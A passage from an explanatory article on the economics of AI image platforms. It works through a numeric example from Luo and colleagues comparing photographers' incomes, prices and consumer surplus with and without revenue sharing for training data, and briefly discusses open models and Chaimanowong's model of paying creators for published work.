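The table applies the formulas to 1,000 buyers and two photographers, one better than the other. The photographers receive 30% of sales of their own pictures. A photographer who leaves takes her pictures out of the AI's training. Staying costs the weaker photographer $516 and the better one $902.

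| | Before AI | AI, no pay for training | AI, photographers share 30% of AI sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a photograph | $27.50 | $35.10 | $62.50 |
| Price of an AI image | None sold | $55.00 | $55.00 |
| Weaker photographer's sales | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Better photographer's sales | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| AI images sold | None | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker photographer's income | $1,031 | $516 | $7,631 |
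| Better photographer's income | $3,506 | $3,675 | $9,038 |
| Platform's income | $10,588 | $42,892 | $38,894 |
| Consumer surplus | $9,813 | $6,209 | $281 |

Without pay for training, the weaker photographer earns money only from her sales. The platform needs her pictures to keep its AI good, so it must let her earn at least $516. It prices photographs fairly low, at $35.10, so that she sells just enough to stay. A higher photograph price would increase AI sales but drive her away.

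Once the platform has to share AI revenue, the photographer can stay without selling anything. The platform raises the price of photographs to $62.50, and most buyers switch to AI images. She sells no photographs but receives $7,631 for her training data. The AI is no better or cheaper than before, so the whole shift comes from the higher price of photographs.

Both photographers gain from the rule. Buyers lose because photographs cost more and the AI is priced at the full value of its images to them. In this example the platform also loses about $4,000, so it would not pay voluntarily. If staying cost each photographer twice as much, the platform would have to make photographs cheaper to keep the photographers, and it would then earn more by paying for training.

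A better AI widens the difference. If photographers are not paid for training data, the platform raises only the price of AI images. If they are paid, it raises the price of photographs too, and if AI images become worth $15 more, nobody buys a photograph. Each photographer then earns $10,500 from training data. Paying photographers by quality instead of equally would move money to the better one but leave the weaker one without customers.

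The result depends on creators being able to withdraw their work. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a platform with permanent rights to old pictures would have less reason to protect their makers' sales, even if it did not pay them for training. Their model also does not determine whether photographers with no customers would keep taking new pictures. The model fits a stock-image site better than Suno, which does not sell the labels' recordings and can't set their price. Spotify will be closer to the model if it sells an AI remixing tool, although it would steer listeners with recommendations rather than the price of each song.

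A free open model would reduce the payments to photographers. If anyone could use it to make an image worth $40 to them, the platform could charge at most $15 for AI images worth $55. Even if all 1,000 buyers chose the platform's AI images, the photographers would share $4,500 instead of $15,263. Rights holders who are paid a percentage of AI revenue therefore have a reason to want good open models kept off the market.

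Paying creators for what they publish, not for training data, can have the opposite effect. In Chaimanowong's model, everyone can use AI for free, as with an open model, and the platform cannot tell which works AI made. AI overproduces some kinds of work and neglects others. Under one plausible setting, a kind of work with four times as many titles as its audience justifies earns half as much per title, and one with a quarter as many earns double. If the platform adds a bonus for some works, more people make valuable ones by hand, and the platform can earn more because its audience gets a better mix. No one has tested either model on a real platform.
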